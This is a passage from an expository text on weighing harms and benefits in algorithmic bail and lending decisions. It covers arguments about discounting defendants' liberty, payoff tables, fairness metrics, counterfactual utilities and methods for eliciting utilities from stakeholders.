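In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson (2018) describes several arguments for this intuition. One is that people who are probably guilty deserve less protection. Another, suggested by the legal scholar Albert Alschuler, is that someone who appears to have committed a serious crime has abused his freedom and so lost part of his claim to it. A third, adapted from H.L.A. Hart, treats detention as a known consequence of choosing to break the law. A fourth, based on the work of R.A. Duff, is that a person whose conduct gives others reason to fear him owes them reassurance, though Duff rejects this as a justification for detention.

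All of these depend on the defendant having committed the alleged crime, and fewer than 70 percent of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. Mayson's main reply is that the state may not take away a person's liberty on the basis of guilt unless it has proved that guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. She relies on the principle, stated by the Supreme Court in *In re Winship* (1970), that the state should not condemn someone while there is reasonable doubt. This principle underlies the presumption of innocence, but she does not rely on the presumption itself because the Court has described it as a rule about the burden of proof at trial that does not apply before trial.

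Mayson admits that this reply has gaps. *Winship* was about final judgments, and it may not cover a decision about a few weeks in jail. It is also unclear whether every burden imposed because of guilt counts as punishment. One could object that police already arrest people on probable cause, but Mayson answers that probable cause justifies the arrest as a step toward a trial, not as a response to guilt. Anyone who wants a discount would also have to say which offenses trigger it, how strong the evidence must be and how much restraint each offense allows. For example, they would have to decide whether a murder charge justifies more restraint than a shoplifting charge even if the shoplifter is more dangerous.

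Mayson wrote in 2018 that nobody was making a serious case for such a system. But *Pretrial Detention and Moral Agency* (2018) argued that preventing future harm can never justify detention on its own, and that any justification must depend partly on what the defendant has done. On this view, nobody may be detained without being accused, so although an accusation can expose someone to detention, requiring one can protect people who have not been accused.

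Stevenson and Mayson leave unresolved the conflict between the ban on pretrial punishment and the impulse to discount. According to a summary of *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* from Mayson's law school, they ask whether their own premise against discounting might be misguided. They answer mostly with a warning that the retributive impulse should be "at most, an occasional and suspect guest" in these decisions, and that the number of people in jail suggests it has run unchecked.

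Even if the intuition is right, it supports only a limited discount. Suppose a guilty person's loss should count half and an innocent person's in full. If the court thinks a defendant is 70 percent likely to be guilty, his loss gets an average weight of 0.65. With Yang's figures, the threshold is 28 percent, still far above the 0.6 percent that follows from ignoring the defendant. The intuition is also about the person whom the defendant threatened. It gives no obvious reason to discount the defendant's liberty against the risk that he will burgle a stranger, and a general score for new arrests does not separate the risk to that person from the risk to strangers.

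A charge is also evidence of danger, and Mayson does not object to using it that way. But this evidence belongs in the probability q. Lowering w as well gives the charge a second effect, which needs its own moral argument.

### Liberty as a right

Some people reject the whole calculation because they think the state may never lock up a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime. Stevenson and Mayson cite the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe for this position. His 1970 article *An Ounce of Detention* opposed the preventive detention policy of John Mitchell, then US attorney general. According to Landes, Tribe thought bail should serve to prevent flight and interference with the trial, while Mitchell wanted it to prevent crime as well.

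Kelman similarly argues that a decision about environmental or safety regulation may be right even if it fails a cost-benefit test. If this applies to detention, more accurate values for D and H would not help, because comparing them is the wrong way to decide.

Stevenson and Mayson answer that liberal democracies already detain people to prevent harm, for instance through civil commitment and immigration detention, and that it is hard to imagine government without such powers. This shows that the practice is common, and perhaps that some of it is necessary, but not that detaining defendants is justified. Someone who accepts quarantine can still object to pretrial detention, because a defendant can choose not to commit a crime, while a sick person cannot choose not to be infectious.

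One could instead treat rights as limits, and weigh costs and benefits only within them. A paper published by Square One (2020), a justice reform project, would allow detention only for a specific risk to the legal process, such as flight, jury tampering or a threat to a witness or victim. General danger to the community would never be enough by itself, however high the risk. Even a 90 percent risk of burglary would not justify detention, and a court could not detain anyone because of the PSA's score for new crime. For flight or witness tampering, the court could still compare harms and set a threshold. It could also detain the man who threatened his former partner without discounting his wellbeing, because a threat to a victim is one of the permitted grounds.

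Mayson describes how a right can be weighed against other interests. Any restraint infringes a person's right, but it violates the right only if it is unjustified. Defendants have the same rights as everyone else, but the needs of the trial can justify some restraints on them that would be unjustified for other people. Preventing unrelated crime is not one of these needs. So a court that wants to detain defendants for general danger should use a threshold it would accept for anyone equally dangerous. Mayson notes that in the study behind the PSA, a high-risk defendant had an 8.6 percent chance of arrest on a new violent charge. A state that would not jail an uncharged person with that risk needs some other reason to jail the defendant.

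One can also keep the calculation and express the right as a very high weight. Landes mentions the extreme case, in which the weight on defendants' gains is so large that the court releases everyone. In the table above, this happens once w reaches about 2.34. But the same weight may not be enough to release everyone if the feared crime is more harmful. If the crime did $5 million of harm, that weight would give a threshold of about 0.9 percent. A limit on the permitted grounds would stay the same however bad the crime. The two sides disagree about whether that is a strength or a weakness. Landes thought that strict adherence to a principle could lead to losses that were too great.

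### When one person's loss is another's gain

Once everyone has standing, some losses partly cancel. A transfer moves money from one person to another without creating or destroying anything. Yang reports that a detained defendant goes on to collect over $10,000 less in public benefits, such as unemployment insurance and tax credits for low earners. The defendant loses this money, but taxpayers keep it. Lost wages are different, in Yang's view, because society also loses the work. (If another unemployed person takes the job, part of the wages may be a transfer too.)

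Yang counts the taxpayers' gain against only part of the defendant's $10,000 loss, because a dollar probably matters more to the defendant than to the average taxpayer. If it matters twice as much, the gain offsets half of the loss and leaves $5,000. Adding that to the earlier figures raises the detention threshold from 43 to 54 percent. A court that ignored the taxpayers' gain and added the full $10,000 would get a threshold of 65 percent.

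Interest on a loan is also a transfer. Suppose that at 10 percent interest, the bank earns 10 cents per dollar lent to someone who repays, and the borrower gains 20 cents after paying the interest. If the rate rose to 15 percent, each would gain 15 cents. The repayment probability at which the bank breaks even would fall from 91 to 87 percent, so it would lend to more people. The total gain from a repaid loan would still be 30 cents, so a threshold based on the total would stay the same.

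### Borrowers who may default

An applicant has no right to a loan in the way that a defendant has a right to liberty. A refusal leaves the applicant with what they already had, so under Zerbe's rule the missed loan would be worth what they would pay for it, not what they would demand to give it up. But the applicant can still have standing, meaning that their gain counts in the sum, even if the bank owes them nothing.

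Borrowers who will default should not be excluded as thieves might be, because default is usually a breach of contract and not a crime, and nobody knows at the time of the decision who will default. The analyst has to decide which of the possible effects of default to include. Take the bank that charges 10 percent and loses the whole dollar on default. Suppose a borrower gains 20 cents by repaying, while one who defaults keeps the dollar but suffers $1.30 of harm through fees, seized property and worse access to credit.

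| What counts for a borrower who defaults | Net value to the borrower | Lend above this chance of repayment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The kept money and the harm | −$0.30 | 81% |
| The harm only | −$1.30 | 88% |
| Neither | 0 | 77% |
| The kept money only | +$1.00 | 0% |

The last row is absurd as a lending policy, but it follows from treating default as a pure transfer from the bank to the borrower. In this example, default is a net loss to society because of the harm it causes. The rule becomes stricter if we leave out the money the borrower keeps, as Zerbe leaves out a thief's gain. Some of the fees are transfers to other lenders, so a full analysis would count them as gains to those lenders.

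A lender that wants to know what its decisions do to people has to count the harm to the borrower. One argument for leaving it out is that the borrower chose the loan. Hart's idea about known consequences seems to fit borrowers better than defendants, since a borrower signs a contract that sets out what happens on default. Enforcing that contract can be fair, but the borrower is still worse off.

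If an applicant who understands the risk still wants the loan, the analyst may have underestimated its value to them. The applicant's choice is weaker evidence of that value when the bank knows the risk better than they do. For example, the earlier borrower with an 85 percent chance of repaying loses 5 cents per dollar on average, but if she thinks her chance is 95 percent, she expects to gain 5 cents and accepts the loan.

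## Write down what each outcome means for the subject

An analyst who counts an applicant's gains and losses has to say what a gain is. One view is that people are better off when they get what they want, and another is that they are better off when their lives feel better. A third is that they are better off when they get what they have good reason to want, even if they don't want it now. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be.

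These measures can give different results for the same decision. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a car loan. She wanted the car, so the refusal is a loss if preferences count. Within a few months she is used to the bus and feels as content as before, so she loses little if only experience counts. She had misread the contract, and would not have wanted the loan if she had understood the full price. If we count what she had reason to want, the refusal left her slightly better off. But the last bus leaves at six, so without a car she cannot take evening work, and this reduces her capabilities whether or not she would have looked for an evening job.

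The choice matters for bail too. A man who has been in jail many times may find another week there less distressing than a first-time defendant would. A court that measured only distress would treat his detention as a minor harm, although he loses the same seven days of freedom.

Hertweck and colleagues define utility as what people have reasons to desire, and leave it to experts and the people affected to find a measure that fits the setting, such as money or health. They count only what a person gains or loses through the decision, not how well off the person is overall. If a rich applicant and a poor one each gain five units of utility from a loan, they therefore count as benefiting equally.

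### The four entries

The subject's payoff table has the same shape as the bank's. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, write it as a formula:

u = w₁₁ × d × y + w₁₀ × d × (1 − y) + w₀₁ × (1 − d) × y + w₀₀ × (1 − d) × (1 − y)

The decision d is 1 if the bank accepts the applicant and 0 if it refuses. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays, or would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. Each w is one entry in the table. Its first subscript is the decision and its second is the outcome, so w₁₀ is the value of getting a loan and defaulting. For any one person, three of the four terms are zero, so the formula gives the entry that applies.

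It becomes useful when we know only the probability of repayment, p. Acceptance is then worth p × w₁₁ + (1 − p) × w₁₀ on average, and refusal is worth p × w₀₁ + (1 − p) × w₀₀. Acceptance is better for the applicant when

p > (w₀₀ − w₁₀) / (w₁₁ − w₀₁ − w₁₀ + w₀₀).

This is the earlier formula L / (L + G) with the applicant's payoffs in place of the bank's. G is how much better off a loan leaves someone who would repay, w₁₁ − w₀₁, and L is how much worse off it leaves someone who would default, w₀₀ − w₁₀. As before, both must be positive.

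The simple version gives everyone the same four weights. Baumann and colleagues note that one could use a separate table of weights for each group, or even each person, and cite Sen's point that the same resource does not give everyone the same capabilities. For example, a car is less useful to someone whose disability makes driving difficult.

### A loan from the applicant's side

Hertweck and colleagues fill in the table for a simplified lending example:

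| | Would repay | Would default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | +10 | −5 |
| Refuse | −1 | 0 |

An applicant who repays gets to use the money as planned, which they value at +10. One who defaults ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow again, which they value at −5. A refused applicant who would have repaid has to spend time applying elsewhere, which is a small harm if other banks will lend to them. A refused applicant who would have defaulted loses nothing by being refused.

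With these numbers, acceptance is worth 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5, and refusal is worth −p. The difference is 16p − 5, so the applicant does better with the loan when

p > 5/16, or about 0.31.

The loan's value has to be compared with the value of refusal, not with zero. At p = 0.32, the loan is worth −0.2 on average and refusal is worth −0.32, so the loan is slightly better even though its value is negative.

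The bank in this example charges 10 percent interest, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of about 0.91. Anyone with a repayment probability between 0.31 and 0.91 would gain on average from a loan that the bank refuses. The earlier applicant with an 88 percent chance of repaying would gain about 9 points by this table, while the bank would lose about 3 cents per dollar lent. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on an exchange rate between points and cents, which neither table contains.

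The size of this gap depends on how much default harms the applicant compared with how much a repaid loan helps. For the applicant's break-even point to reach the bank's, default would have to be worth −110 to the applicant, a loss ten times the gain from a repaid loan. That ratio is high, but close to the nine to one of the earlier borrower, who gained 10 cents by repaying and lost 90 cents by defaulting.

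Hertweck and colleagues chose the numbers themselves as an illustration, so the 0.31 should not be taken as a fact about borrowers. Gupta and colleagues later used the same table for the German credit data and a synthetic dataset, and multiplied its values by ten for data from the lender Home Credit. An actual lending threshold would depend on the exact values, although Gupta and colleagues say that their theoretical results do not and that the constants are not meant as normative prescriptions.

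### What the applicant can do after a refusal

The −1 rests on the assumption that another bank will lend. Gupta and colleagues point out that refusing a qualified applicant can do much more harm when the applicant has few alternatives, which is often the case for people from disadvantaged groups. Suppose a woman needs to repair her car to keep her job and no other lender will accept her, so the −1 becomes −6. The loan is now better for her when 21p exceeds 5, which means when p is above about 0.24. If two applicants each have a 27 percent chance of repaying, refusal is better by about 0.7 points for the one who can go to another bank, while the loan is better by about the same amount for the one who can't.

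The 0 may also need to change. If a refused applicant turns to a payday lender and defaults there, the refusal has not protected them from default.

There is also a problem with the original −1. If another bank approves a refused applicant, that applicant ends up with a loan, which the table values at +10 if they repay it. After subtracting 1 for the lost time, refusal should be worth +9. Hertweck and colleagues seem to measure acceptance against having no loan at all, but refusal against having a loan from someone else. Putting both on the same footing makes a large difference:

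| After a refusal | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default | Loan is better above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original table | −1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| No other lender, urgent need | −6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Only a payday lender, urgent need | −6 | −3 | 0.11 |
| Another bank lends, but only to people who will repay | +9 | 0 | 0.83 |

For an applicant who would repay, this bank's loan is worth only 1 point more than a refusal in the last row, because the applicant can get the same loan from a second bank. The row is an ideal case, since no bank can identify exactly who will repay. If the second bank uses the same credit score as the first, it will probably refuse the same people, and one of the rows above applies instead. Before filling in either entry, an analyst needs to know what happens to applicants after a refusal.

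### Baseline and scale

The numbers in a payoff table have no natural zero or unit. Hertweck and colleagues show how to fix both, by setting the refusal of someone who would default to 0 and a repaid loan to 1. This means subtracting the first outcome's original value from every entry, then dividing by the difference between the two original values. The loan table becomes +1, −0.5, −0.1 and 0, and the break-even point is still 0.5/1.6, or 0.31. Adding 5 to every entry also leaves it at 0.31, and so does Gupta and colleagues' multiplication by ten. For one person, only the ratios between differences matter, such as a default harming the borrower half as much as a repaid loan helps.

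The rescaling can reverse harms and benefits when it is applied to bail. If d = 1 means detention and y = 1 means that the defendant would commit a crime if released, the formula assigns 1 to detaining a would-be offender and 0 to release without a new crime. The first outcome is worse for the defendant, so the formula divides by a negative number and counts every harm as a benefit. It works only if the outcome set to 1 is better for the subject than the outcome set to 0.

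Rescaling also removes information we need to compare people. Suppose a repaid loan would bring one applicant a slightly newer phone and another an operation. If we rescale each applicant's table separately, both repaid loans have a utility of 1, and a lender with money for only one can't tell from the tables which matters more. To add or compare utilities across people, we need a common unit, which is much harder to justify than a unit for one person.

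We also need a common baseline. Suppose a lending rule gives men and women 4 points of utility each on average, measured from their situation before they applied. If someone measures the women's utility from a baseline 2 points lower, women appear to get 6, and the rule looks unfair to men even though no decision has changed. If the baseline or the unit changes in the same way for both groups, equal averages stay equal, as Baumann and colleagues note.

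### Fairness metrics as payoff tables

As noted earlier, equal approval rates can mean equal average utility. This holds when the payoff table has w₁₁ and w₁₀ equal to 1 and the other two entries equal to 0, because a group's average utility is then its approval rate.

Other metrics also restrict whose utility counts. Baumann and colleagues call the feature that does this a claim differentiator, because it separates people with different moral claims to a benefit. If only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, we compare utilities among them alone. With the loan table above, and T for the share of these people whom the bank accepts, their average utility is

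10T − (1 − T) = 11T − 1.

T is the true positive rate. If the bank accepts 80 percent of the men who would repay and 60 percent of the women who would, these men average 7.8 points and these women 5.6. The averages are equal only when the rates are equal, so equal utility for people who would repay means equality of opportunity. The same is true of any table in which the two entries for these people differ from each other and are the same for both groups.

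| Metric | Accepted, repays | Accepted, defaults | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default | Who has a claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Everyone |
| True positive rate | 1 | ignored | 0 | ignored | People who would repay |
| False positive rate | ignored | 1 | ignored | 0 | People who would default |
| Share of accepted who repay | 1 | 0 | ignored | ignored | People accepted |
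| Share of refused who would repay | ignored | ignored | 1 | 0 | People refused |

The last row is an odd description of utility because it gives a point to someone the bank wrongly refused. The sign doesn't matter if we only require the two groups to be equal, but it would if we wanted to make the worse-off group as well off as possible.

Writing the metrics this way shows what a person has to believe to defend one. Someone who demands equal true positive rates in lending assumes that a loan benefits every repaying borrower equally, and that what happens to defaulters is irrelevant to fairness. Changing the defaulters' utility from −5 to −500 would not change the metric.

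Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, criticize the classical metrics for assuming that a favorable decision is worth the same whatever the outcome. Equal acceptance rates can hide a difference in how well two groups fare. Suppose a bank accepts half of each group. In the first, 90 percent of the accepted applicants repay and 50 percent of the refused applicants would have repaid. In the second, the figures are 60 and 30 percent. By the loan table, the first group averages 4 points per applicant and the second 1.85.

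Baumann and colleagues give a hypothetical medical case in which equalizing the rates does direct harm. A new cancer drug cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients serious side effects. Utility is the healthy life lost over a year, so losing the whole year would be −1. An untreated patient loses 0.4, a patient cured without side effects loses nothing, and one with side effects loses 0.8. Treatment is better for patients with more than a 50 percent chance of avoiding side effects, so the hospital treats only them. Minority patients are more prone to side effects, so fewer of them qualify. Raising their treatment rate to match the majority's means treating patients whose chance is below 50 percent. A patient with a 40 percent chance loses 0.48 on average with the drug and 0.4 without it.

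### What would have happened otherwise

The refusal row of the loan table depends on what a refused applicant would have done with the money, which the bank never sees. The same applies to detention in bail decisions, where detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble seems worse than detaining someone who would have committed a robbery.

Part of this difference belongs in the defendant's own payoff table. Jail may be just as unpleasant for a defendant who would commit a new crime as for one who would not, but release is worth less to the first if it leads to a new arrest. If detention is worth −10, release without a new crime 0 and release followed by a new arrest −4, detention leaves the law-abiding defendant 10 points worse off than release and the other defendant 6 points worse off.

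The other part is a moral judgment that needless detention is a wrong in itself. We can add it to the court's table as an extra cost r for each detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. With the harm H, the detention cost C and the risk q from the court's earlier table, the court detains when

q > (C + r) / (H + r).

If H is 10 and C is 2, the threshold is 20 percent without the extra loss r and 33 percent when r is 2. An analyst who has included the law-abiding defendant's larger loss in C should not count it again in r.

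The court can never observe which of its detainees would have stayed out of trouble, but the formula needs only q, which can in principle be estimated from similar defendants who went free. Koch and Imai (2025) explain in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that, for this to work, the score for a decision must be a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each possible decision, and the recorded information must account for why some people were detained and others released. They also prove that with only two possible decisions, every such score is equivalent to an ordinary payoff table. Here, penalizing each needless detention by r leads to the same decisions as rewarding each successful release by r. With three or more options, such as release, supervision and detention, these scores can lead to decisions that no ordinary table would.

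Scoring becomes difficult when it depends on both what happened to the subject and what would have happened under a different decision. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) starts from the medical principle "do no harm". A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived without treatment than to fail to save one whom treatment would have saved. Applying this principle requires knowing how many patients would live only if untreated, and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

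Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, carry the idea over to cash bail, where a defendant must put up money to go free. They sort defendants into four types:

| Type | Rearrested if released without bail | Rearrested if given cash bail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

After a judge sets bail, neither a safe defendant nor a preventable one is rearrested, so an ordinary payoff table gives both outcomes the same value. A counterfactual table can give bail a lower value for the safe defendant because it prevented no rearrest. In a trial in four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues looked at defendants for whom the PSA recommended release but the judge, who had not seen the recommendation, required cash bail. Within two years, 14 percent were rearrested. The other 86 percent were either safe or preventable,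 and the records cannot show how many were in each group.

Some researchers simplify the problem by ruling out one type of defendant. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) assumes that nobody commits a crime only because of being detained. That is plausible while the person is in jail, but harder to accept over a longer period, in which a detained defendant may lose a job and then commit a crime.

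A randomized experiment does not solve the problem either. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give a hypothetical example in which 86 percent of defendants avoid rearrest with cash bail and 83 percent avoid it without. An experiment could establish both figures. But bail might prevent a few rearrests and cause none, or prevent many and cause almost as many. Suppose the court thinks a rearrest that bail causes is twice as bad as one that bail fails to prevent, and ignore the burden of bail itself. Per 100 defendants, the possibilities include:

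| Rearrests caused by bail | Rearrests prevented by bail | Net score for bail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.4 | +2.4 |
| 2.4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 11.9 | 14.3 | −9.5 |
| 14.3 | 16.7 | −11.9 |

Koch and colleagues use the third row, which follows if a defendant's outcome with bail is statistically independent of the outcome without it. That assumption is convenient but not very believable, since people who are rearrested under one decision are probably more likely to be rearrested under the other. The first and last rows are the extremes that the two percentages allow. If the court counted both kinds of rearrest equally, the net score would be +2.4 in every row, so it would not matter which row is correct.

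Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the rule whose worst possible shortfall against a comparison policy is smallest. In this example, if the comparison is releasing everyone, the court should release, because bail might do 11.9 points worse. If the comparison is setting bail for everyone, the court should set bail, because release might do 2.4 points worse. If the comparison is the best choice in hindsight, the court should release, because the worst shortfall is 2.4 points for release and 11.9 for bail. Choosing the comparison is therefore another value judgment the court has to make. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommended rules varied substantially with the utilities and the comparison policy.

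Some statisticians think counterfactual utilities are incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil applied the same probabilities to Russian roulette, with one gun that kills with probability 1/6 and another that kills with probability 1/7. An asymmetric score can favor the deadlier gun, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues reply that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they range over everything that could have happened, including under the decision not taken. They add that the same ranking looks reasonable for bail, where a court may care more about causing harm than about failing to prevent it.

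The reply seems right about coherence, but it makes these scores fit the court's table better than the defendant's. In this example, a defendant who only wanted to avoid rearrest would choose bail, for the same reason anyone would choose the safer gun.

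## Elicit utilities from people, and test the answers

Hertweck and colleagues made up the +10 and −5 in their loan table. A bank or court that wants real values has to ask people for them, which it can do in several ways.

| Method | Sample question | What the answer gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay to avoid a week in jail? | An amount of money |
| Standard gamble | Would you rather spend 30 days in jail for certain, or take a 90 percent chance of going home today and a 10 percent chance of a year in jail? | A place for the 30 days on a scale from a year in jail to going home |
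| Time trade-off | How many months with an ankle monitor at home would you accept to avoid one month in jail? | An exchange rate between two harms |
| Paired comparison | Here are the detentions and crimes under two bail policies. Which do you prefer? | Upper and lower limits on the relative weights |
| Deliberation | Now that this panel has heard from former detainees, crime victims and court staff, what should a week of detention count for? | An agreed value, with reasons |
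| Auction | How much do you bid for a correct prediction about yourself? | An amount of money, under rules that discourage exaggeration |

The standard gamble, like the payoff table, comes from expected utility theory. If going home has a value of 1 and a year in jail has a value of 0, someone who finds the two options in the sample question equally good values 30 days in jail at 0.9, so a month is a tenth as bad for them as a year. People who dislike gambling may choose the certain month even if they dread it, and their answers then understate how bad they expect jail to be.

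For a loan, the same method gives the applicant's break-even point directly, by asking how likely repayment would have to be before they preferred the loan to a refusal. If they answer one in three, and a refusal is worth 0, then default is half as bad for them as a repaid loan is good, which is the ratio in Hertweck and colleagues' table.

Paired comparisons narrow down a value step by step. Suppose a respondent prefers a policy that detains 1,000 fewer people and allows 50 more robberies. For this respondent, a robbery is less than 20 times as bad as a detention. If they then reject a policy that detains 1,000 fewer people and allows 200 more robberies, a robbery is more than five times as bad. In the court's payoff table, these answers put the detention threshold between 5 and 20 percent, and a question about 100 robberies would narrow the range further.

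The gamble measures how bad jail would be for the respondent, while the comparison of policies measures how the respondent would weigh detentions against crimes. A court needs both, for different parts of the calculation. (Relative harm valuation, the method behind Stevenson and Mayson's survey, compares jail with being the victim of a crime.)

### Who answers

Criminologists have put time trade-off questions to people serving sentences and to the officials who supervise or sentence them. *A Comparison of Punishment Exchange Rates* (Flory, May and colleagues, 2006) surveyed about 230 probation and parole officers and about 600 probationers and parolees. The two groups gave significantly different exchange rates between punishments. *Offenders, Judges, and Officers Rate the Relative Severity of Alternative Sanctions* (Moore, May and Wood, 2008) added judges from Kentucky and compared nine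 alternatives with a year in a medium-security prison. Judges and officers rated the alternatives as milder than offenders did.

This matters when an official tries to be lenient. Suppose a judge thinks two years of an alternative sanction are as bad as one year in prison, but the offender thinks one year of the alternative is just as bad as that year in prison. If the judge replaces a one-year prison term with two years of the alternative, the judge thinks the harm is unchanged, but for the offender it has doubled. These respondents were all rating sentences after conviction, so their exchange rates do not apply directly to defendants awaiting trial. Still, the people who impose pretrial restrictions probably also judge their severity differently from the people who live under them.

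In *Alternative punishments*, laypeople set much larger fines and many more hours of community service than federal judges did. The paper attributes the difference to judges not treating fines and community service as measurable on the same scale as incarceration. If so, a judge asked to convert a week in jail into dollars may not have an equivalent amount in mind.

It seems best to ask each group about what it knows. Defendants and borrowers can describe their own losses, and experts can estimate how often detention costs someone a job. Neither group has special authority over how much a defendant's liberty should count against public safety. That question is better put to the public or to a panel of representatives, as long as the panel includes people who have been in jail.

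### The ratios that officials choose

Agencies that build criminal-justice forecasts already collect values, but from officials. Richard Berk, a criminologist who pioneered machine learning for these forecasts, has the agency state a cost ratio, which is how many times worse it is to miss a dangerous person than to raise a false alarm. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes a model built for Philadelphia's probation department that predicts who will be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. When the researchers pressed officials for a number, the officials generally agreed on about 10 to 1. By the break-even formula, the department should then act on any risk above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

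This ratio reflects the department's preferences. The officials thought the main loss from a false alarm was the cost of extra services, "which might be a good idea regardless". They do not seem to have counted the burden of closer supervision on someone who would have harmed nobody. If that burden were as large as the department's own loss, the ratio would fall to 5 to 1 and the threshold would rise to 17 percent.

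People can also easily misread what a ratio covers. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), a published criticism of the murder model, describes the false positive as keeping someone in prison without need. But the department wanted the forecasts to allocate supervision, not to decide who should go back to prison. A court that used the 10 to 1 ratio for detention decisions would make a similar mistake, since the officials never assigned a value to the harm of jail.

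The criticism's main objection is that the ratio between the numbers of two kinds of error is different from the ratio between their harms. The model made about ten false alarms for every offender it missed, and Berk and colleagues took this to mean that it followed the 10 to 1 ratio. About 1.1 percent of the people in the training data faced a charge. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, the model correctly classified 43 percent of the people who committed a homicide and 93 percent of those who did not. Out of 10,000 people, it would miss about 63 of the 110 offenders and raise about 690 false alarms. If a missed offender counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the total harm is 630 + 690 = 1,320 units. Treating everyone as low risk would miss all 110 offenders, for a total of only 1,100 units.

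The model becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 15 to 1. Either the model did not fit the officials' values, or they cared more about missed murders than they had said. One can test any elicited ratio by working out which ratio the resulting decisions imply and taking it back to the people who chose the first one.

Ratios for other forecasts vary widely. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013) covers the same department's later tool, which predicts serious crimes in general. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) uses a ratio for violent crime that it calls consistent with many stakeholders' priorities. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), officials in charge of arraignments, where courts often decide on release, chose a provisional ratio. *Using Regression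 Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats a false alarm as the worse mistake when predicting missed court dates. The thresholds below come from the break-even formula and treat each forecast as a choice between two actions.

| Predicted event | Cost of a miss : cost of a false alarm | Act above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder or attempted murder, on probation or parole | 10 : 1 | 9% |
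| Arrest for a violent crime after release | 8 : 1 | 11% |
| Serious crime on probation | 2.6 : 1 | 28% |
| New arrest after arraignment | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Missed court date | 1 : 2 | 67% |

Some of this variation is reasonable, because a murder is worse than a missed court date. But budgets also affect the numbers. After weeks of examining caseloads and staffing, the Philadelphia officials decided that about 15 percent of probationers should count as high risk. That share determines the threshold, which determines the cost ratio that the decisions imply.

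Geoffrey Barnes, one of the tool's developers, told the National Institute of Justice that an agency's leaders must choose the balance of errors because they have to live with the consequences. But the people under supervision have to live with the consequences too, so the same argument would give them a say. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) reports that stakeholders usually agree on a ratio quickly, but that other groups might well choose a different one. The stakeholders may agree quickly only because none of them has been on probation.

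### Recovering weights from comparisons

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used paired comparisons in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* to find out what people want from the American system for allocating donor hearts. Researchers running earlier surveys often asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked about the results of the whole system, and used a computer to find the allocation policy that best achieves the results people want.

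Each question showed two sets of results. In one pair, the second option raised the one-year survival rate on the waiting list from 53.5 to 67.4 percent, but lowered the transplant rate for patients from poor communities from 62.6 to 57.2 percent. Respondents could pick either option or say the choice was too close to call. The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of six results, so each answer rules out some combinations of weights. The program then chooses the next question to narrow down the remaining combinations.

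Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering about 40 questions each. On average, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the years of life gained per donor heart and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. Transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups got about 0.1 each, and the distance a heart travels got 0.04.

The researchers then tested the weights on each person's answers to ten new questions. The weights predicted 76 percent of these answers, or 80 percent excluding the "too close to call" responses. Most of the errors were on close pairs. Counting wrong predictions as correct when the options were within 0.1 of each other on the learned scale raised accuracy to 94 percent. Language models that read people's answers and written explanations did not predict better than the weighted sum.

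In a simulation with data from 2019, a policy built on the average weights achieved 95 percent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the existing policy. Both figures use the values of those 26 people to measure utility, so we can't infer from them whether patients or the public would agree.

A court could use the same method to compare bail policies by detentions, new crimes and missed court dates. The answers would give a weight for each outcome, but they would not measure how much a month in jail harms a particular defendant. A weighted sum also cannot represent a respondent who thinks people have a right not to be detained for general dangerousness, however many crimes that would prevent. The method would still assign that respondent some number of prevented crimes that makes detention acceptable.

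### Questions that steer the answers

*Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) tested whether thinking about the subjects' utility changes which fairness metric people choose. The experiment took place in a Zurich laboratory in March 2024, with 109 participants who had a background in science or engineering and a mean age of 23. They read about an employment agency that uses predictions to decide which job seekers to coach, and chose how to compare its treatment of Black and white job seekers.

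In the baseline group, 54 people picked one of four metrics from a list. The other 55 people first chose one of three utility tables. In one table, everyone who gets coaching benefits; in another, only those who then find a job benefit; in the third, everyone the model classifies correctly benefits. This group then chose whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find a job after coaching. The two choices determined the metric.

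| What the metric compares | Baseline group | Prompted group | Expected in the prompted group from random picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the predictions | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Share who get coaching | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Share who get coaching, among those who would find a job | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Share who get coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 | 9 |

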